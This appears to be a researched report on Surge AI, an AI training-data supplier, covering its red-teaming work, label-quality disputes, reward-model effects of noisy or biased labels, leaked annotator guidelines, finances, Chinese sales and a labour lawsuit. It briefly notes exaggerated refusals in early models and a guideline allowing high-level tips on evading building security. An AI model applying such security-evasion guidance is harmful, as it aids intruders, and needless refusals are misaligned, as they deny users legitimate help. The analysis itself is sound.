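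The other public evidence is from 2022. Surge AI's *Case Studies* mentions workflows for "complicated adversarial testing" that the company developed for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In December of that year Surge AI published a post on the general method of using red teams for adversarial training, in which a model learns from the attacks that succeed. Anthropic's red-teaming paper is a much better guide to how Anthropic used red-team conversations, although Surge AI did not supply them.

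### Google's emotion labels

Surge's best-known evidence for its argument about quality concerns a Google dataset. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presented 58,000 Reddit comments, labelled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral, and reported that the labels were high quality. According to *Google Emotions*, a tutorial on finding bad labels, 82 people worked on the dataset, and at least three should have checked each comment.

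In July 2022 Chen published *30% of Google's Emotions Dataset is Mislabeled*. Surge AI had noticed problems when it tried to train a model on the dataset, so it took 1,000 comments at random and asked its own workers whether the original emotion labels were reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. One comment, an excited shout containing a swear word, had a negative label. Chen blamed the lack of context around the comments and the use of labellers who might not know American idioms, culture or sarcasm.

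The sample was large enough to put the true figure between about 28% and 34%, if chance were the only source of error. The method is a bigger concern, because Surge's workers judged labels they could already see, and they were working for a company that had gone looking for mistakes. A fairer test would have shown them Google's label beside a new one without saying which was which. It would also have put Surge's own labels through the same check. Emotions are ambiguous, so some labels would probably have failed no matter who wrote them. Still, the examples of misread slang are convincing, and they support Chen's point about agreement, since three people who don't know an expression can all misread it in the same way.

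The Next Web (2022) reported that Google had sent the comments to an outside company for labelling. Surge criticised those labels in its study, so the study is not evidence that Google bought data from Surge.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Errors of this size may sound ruinous, but the effect depends on what kind of errors they are. Suppose that 90% of people truly prefer answer A to answer B, and that annotators record the opposite of their real choice 30% of the time, at random. The share of labels favouring A is then

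0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The first term counts people who prefer A and record it correctly. The second counts people who prefer B but record A by mistake.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's. The gap would be ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2, with perfect labels, and the random errors reduce it to ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. This makes the reward model's confidence in its ranking much lower, but it still ranks A first.

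More data also helps. With 25 such labels, a majority would favour A about 95% of the time, and with 100, more than 99%. Laboratories rarely collect that many labels on a single pair, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar pairs and can average out errors across them. The smaller gap still matters if a laboratory adds this score to others, such as one for safety, because the preference for A will then count for too little.

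A bias that many annotators share does not average out. Suppose A is plain and correct, while B is wrong but full of headings and bold text. If 60% of annotators skim and always choose B, and the other 40% read carefully and choose A nine times out of ten, A gets only 36% of the votes. A's score minus B's becomes ln(0.36/0.64), or about −0.58, so the reward model ranks B first. A million more comparisons from the same people would only make that ranking more certain. This is the best argument for Chen's view of quality, and it makes his complaint about LMArena more serious than a 30% error rate alone would be.

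### Whether annotators have a preference to report

Both calculations assume that careful people have a real preference, which annotators record well or badly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. It draws on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions about which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

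They looked for signs of this in two public datasets of human ratings of AI prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone had rated exactly the same exchange more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference, and that in 14 they had constructed one on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases and don't show how many of PRISM's ratings are unreliable overall.

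The results on harm are more worrying. In PluriHarms, the other dataset, annotators rated how harmful a prompt was. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's control systems while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of this may reflect real differences between the prompts, since the researchers decided which were equivalent, but that can hardly explain a gap between 100 and 0.

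Less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A laboratory that treated the inconsistent annotators' answers as random noise would therefore adopt a more permissive standard without intending to. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, as is the case in much of ordinary RLHF.

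Better annotators could fix part of this. A nuclear engineer would probably recognise that the two reactor requests are the same, and someone who knows American slang would have labelled some of Google's comments correctly. Careful workers would also make fewer obvious mistakes, such as the 47 points one person gave to an AI that had only repeated the prompt. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits, psychological traits and behaviour did little to predict who would be inconsistent, and that the problem persisted among people who passed attention checks. Hiring on credentials alone is therefore unlikely to solve it.

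The laboratory has to fix other problems itself. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently, so the laboratory has to say which it wants. Expertise also cannot settle whether a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" is balanced or evasive. One annotator scored the same answer 87 and 54, and both scores are defensible.

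This complicates Chen's case against measuring agreement. Two people who disagree about a poem may have different tastes, or neither may have much of an opinion. Asking each of them again a few weeks later would help distinguish these cases. A supplier could do this cheaply by repeating a small share of its tasks, and it would suit poetry better than counting how often annotators agree.

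## What leaked documents, press reports and a lawsuit add

Annotators need instructions on what counts as a good answer to judge consistently. Surge keeps its instructions confidential, but in July 2025 journalists found two sets in online files that anyone with the link could open. One set came from a project for Anthropic. The other contained safety rules for chatbots, and press coverage does not link it to a particular laboratory.

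### The list of websites

Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge's annotators could and could not use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models. It listed more than 120 permitted sites and sat in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider raised the matter, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Annotators could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but not The New York Times or Reddit. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which quotes the original article, says the work was meant to make the model sound more "helpful, honest, and harmless", three words Anthropic has long used for its own goals.

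The list covered only what annotators could use in their work, so it doesn't show what was in the far larger body of text that Claude was first trained on.

It is unclear why some sites were off limits, but legal caution seems more likely than doubts about quality. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, and Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, the month before the leak became public. Doubts about quality might explain why Reddit was off limits, but they hardly explain why The New York Times was too when Bloomberg was allowed.

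An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that an outside vendor had created the document without Anthropic's involvement or knowledge. Surge declined to comment on that point. Anthropic had an obvious reason to distance itself from a list that publishers might object to, but its account is plausible. Surge advertises in a case study that Anthropic's researchers could start a job without spending months on guidelines, which leaves Surge to fill in the details. If Anthropic's account is right, Surge was deciding which publications could influence Claude's answers without Anthropic knowing.

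Surge wrote the spreadsheet for its own workers, not to impress customers, so it also supports the case study's basic claim that Surge's annotators helped to fine-tune Anthropic's models.

### The safety guidelines

A few days earlier, Inc. magazine's *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) had reported on a long training document that Surge left public on Google Docs. The article describes it as guidance for contract workers who train chatbots on sensitive topics, including medical advice, sexually explicit content, violence and hate speech. Surge had last updated the document on 16 July 2024.

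Under these guidelines, Futurism reported, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may explain in general, high-level terms how to avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. The guidelines make a similarly fine distinction for 3D-printed guns. Such rules let annotators reward something better than a flat refusal, which might reduce the exaggerated caution that Bai and colleagues found in Anthropic's early models. But they are hard to apply, because someone who knows how to avoid security and find an unsecured entrance already has much of the answer to the forbidden question. Guidelines that depend this heavily on wording could lead even careful workers to contradict themselves, as one annotator did over the two nuclear reactor requests.

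Futurism took the leak as a sign that chatbots still depend on a "patchwork of exploited knowledge workers". The guidelines show that contractors make delicate decisions about what a chatbot may say, but they do not show how Surge treats those contractors.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It said the examples were deliberately provocative because its models have to learn what danger looks like, as a doctor has to know illness. The document's stated age is hard to reconcile with an update only a year before the leak, although Surge may have been revising an older text. The claim about internal research could well be true, since Surge trains its own models to test its data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have used different rules, so the office-building ruling is not necessarily a policy of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

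### Revenue and customers

Surge is a private company, and most figures for its business come from journalists and investment researchers. The best-known figure is revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives this in its profile *Surge AI* as its own estimate of *annualised* revenue, which usually means revenue from a shorter period scaled up to a year. The estimate roughly agrees with The Information's earlier report. Sacra's profile is not reliable in every detail. It dates Surge's founding to 2021, a year after Chen's launch post.

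*Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports 2025 revenue of $1.4 billion and says that Chen owns 75% of the company. Its valuation of up to $30 billion comes from talks about a first outside investment, and nobody may have invested at that price.

Anthropic is the best documented of Surge's customers. Contrary Research says it became a customer in 2022, and the sandwiching experiment that Anthropic and Surge published together that November independently confirms the date. The leaked spreadsheet and the work on Anthropic's human baseline in 2026 suggest the relationship lasted.

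The evidence for Google is weaker, because it comes almost entirely from the press and from people promoting Surge. Reports put Google's contract at more than $100 million a year, but the origin of that figure is unclear and Surge does not disclose what its customers pay. The amount is plausible, though. Sacra attributes Surge's growth mainly to about 12 frontier laboratories, and $1.2 billion split equally among 12 customers would be $100 million each. Google is one of the largest and could easily spend more than the average.

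OpenAI became a client in 2021, according to Contrary Research, and OpenAI's two papers from that year confirm this. Sources disagree about what happened later. According to one profile published in 2026, OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025. Moreau's March 2026 article fits that account, naming Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic as customers but not OpenAI, though this is weak evidence because the article also omits Google. But the notes to Unsupervised Learning's mid-December 2025 podcast interview with Chen, *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), say in the present tense that Surge works with OpenAI, and Sacra lists OpenAI among Surge's most notable customers.

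None of these sources cites a contract or a statement from OpenAI. Podcast notes and company profiles often repeat old customer lists, and Surge benefits from having OpenAI's name on them. Surge worked for OpenAI in 2021, but it is unknown whether it still did in 2026. OpenAI's use of Surge's GDP.pdf benchmark that year doesn't establish that Surge was working for it.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

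For years, Scale AI was the best-known company in this business. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's new superintelligence group. Other laboratories then cut back their work with Scale. They did so to keep Meta from seeing the data they wanted most, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a January 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry.

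A data supplier learns a lot about its customers from their orders. If a laboratory suddenly asks for 5,000 difficult tax problems with worked solutions, the supplier can infer that the laboratory's next model is meant to do taxes and that its current one does them badly. The supplier learns even more from the instructions, which describe what the laboratory considers a good answer. Few companies would want a direct competitor to own half of a business that holds this information.

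Surge was an obvious alternative because it had no outside investors and already worked for most of the same laboratories. But its revenue had passed $1 billion in 2024, before Meta bought its stake in Scale, so the deal cannot explain how Surge became so large. SemiAnalysis also says that work was already moving from Scale to suppliers such as Surge. If the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are both right, Surge grew by only about 17% in the year of the deal, even though its main rival had just lost much of its business. This suggests that other suppliers took a good part of Scale's work.

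### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Laboratories that left Scale over Meta's stake could have similar worries about their other suppliers. On 5 August 2026, Forbes reported that American data companies, including Surge, were doing business with Chinese AI laboratories. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk about the Forbes investigation, describes sales teams from the large data companies meeting Chinese buyers at a machine learning conference in Seoul. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

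Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance who were estimating the size of the market. The estimate is therefore second-hand, from people who work in the industry, and it doesn't show how much of the money went to Surge.

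The amounts reported for individual companies account for only a small part of the $500 million total. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor gets about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese laboratories. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so that share is probably around $6 million a quarter, or $25 million a year. Together the two companies account for about $75 million, so either other suppliers sell much more or the $500 million figure is too high.

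The evidence about Surge is weaker. Forbes reported that Chen had travelled to China to meet laboratory executives, which shows interest but not a sale. Surge replied that it does not disclose its customers. When the New York Post asked Surge and three other suppliers for comment later that month, none responded (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

In January, SemiAnalysis said it believed that Surge sold RL environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these had played a major part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Surge ran its own training experiment with GLM-4.6, but anyone can download that model, so the experiment is not evidence that Z.ai was a customer. In November, ChinaTalk named Surge as one of nine companies connected with Chinese laboratories' work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese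 AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that ChinaTalk's evidence varied from company to company. ChinaTalk had reviewed data indicating that Mercor sold environments to Alibaba, but EconoTimes mentions nothing as specific about Surge.

These reports make it likely that Surge has sought Chinese customers and fairly likely that it has some. They do not show that it resold anything it had made for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Leakage through shared methods is more plausible. Roko's Basilisk argues that suppliers develop their methods on custom projects for American laboratories, then use the same methods to make standard datasets for several buyers. A Chinese laboratory that buys one can skip months of trial and error. Surge has a range of these ready-made datasets, although its catalogue does not show who buys them.

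A laboratory can pay for exclusive use of an environment, which costs four to five times the ordinary price according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). This keeps a competitor from getting the same files, but the supplier's staff still know what they learned while building them.

Such sales appear to be legal. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but Dagher, who studies AI policy at Yale, finds that almost no law covers the sale of training data to Chinese AI companies. A Justice Department rule prohibits selling Americans' personal data to China in bulk, but it excludes data that does not relate to an individual, such as the invented emails and invoices of a simulated company.

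Dagher wants the president to extend that rule. Suppliers could not sell custom training data to listed Chinese developers, and before any other sale they would have to find out who owned the customer and what the data was for. Public datasets would be exempt. Dagher thinks the government could enforce this because each supplier has only a handful of large customers, and any of its thousands of contractors could earn a reward for reporting a violation.

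Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would harm American open-source AI because only the two or three richest labs could afford to build their own networks of experts. His objection assumes that American suppliers depend on Chinese customers. Mercor plainly doesn't, since they provide only about 2% of its revenue, though a smaller company such as AfterQuery might. Scale AI turned down a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds while its rivals kept selling, which is an argument for a rule that binds all suppliers equally.

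Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, told the New York Post that companies wanting government contracts should not help businesses that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Such a rule could directly affect Surge, which has listed the US Army and Air Force among its customers.

### The annotators' lawsuit

On 20 May 2025 Clarkson Law Firm filed a proposed class action against Surge in a California state court, on behalf of one annotator and others in the same position. The firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* accuses Surge of deliberately treating its annotators as independent contractors when they are employees. As contractors they have no right to California's minimum wage, overtime pay, or meal and rest breaks. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), the complaint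 says this gave Surge a "major windfall in labor costs". It names Meta and OpenAI as companies whose projects the annotators worked on.

The suit also alleges that Surge closely controls how and when people work, ends projects without warning, and does not pay for the extensive training and testing it requires before a project. These are one side's allegations, and Clarkson Law Firm has also sued Scale AI and Mercor over the issue (Clarkson's *AI Taskers and Trainers Class Action Lawsuit*). But Josh Dzieza wrote in The Verge that unpaid training and tight control were both systemic in the industry when he investigated annotation work two years earlier (Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*).

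Control matters because California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition looks hard for Surge to meet, because its business is selling annotators' work. Surge's detailed tracking of each worker helps Chen sell the data, but a lawyer for the annotators could use it as evidence of control.

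Surge has said that the suit is without merit. It is unclear how far the case had got by late 2026.

Whatever a court decides, the case gives some idea of who supplies the human feedback. Surge says most of its workers live in English-speaking countries. One of Clarkson's lawyers describes some annotators in the industry as very well educated people who are treated worse than fast-food workers. If the allegation about unpaid tests is true, the tests could affect the data as well as the workers. A long unpaid test screens out people who do poor work, but also good candidates who can't afford to work for nothing, and a doctor or engineer with other offers may not bother to finish it.
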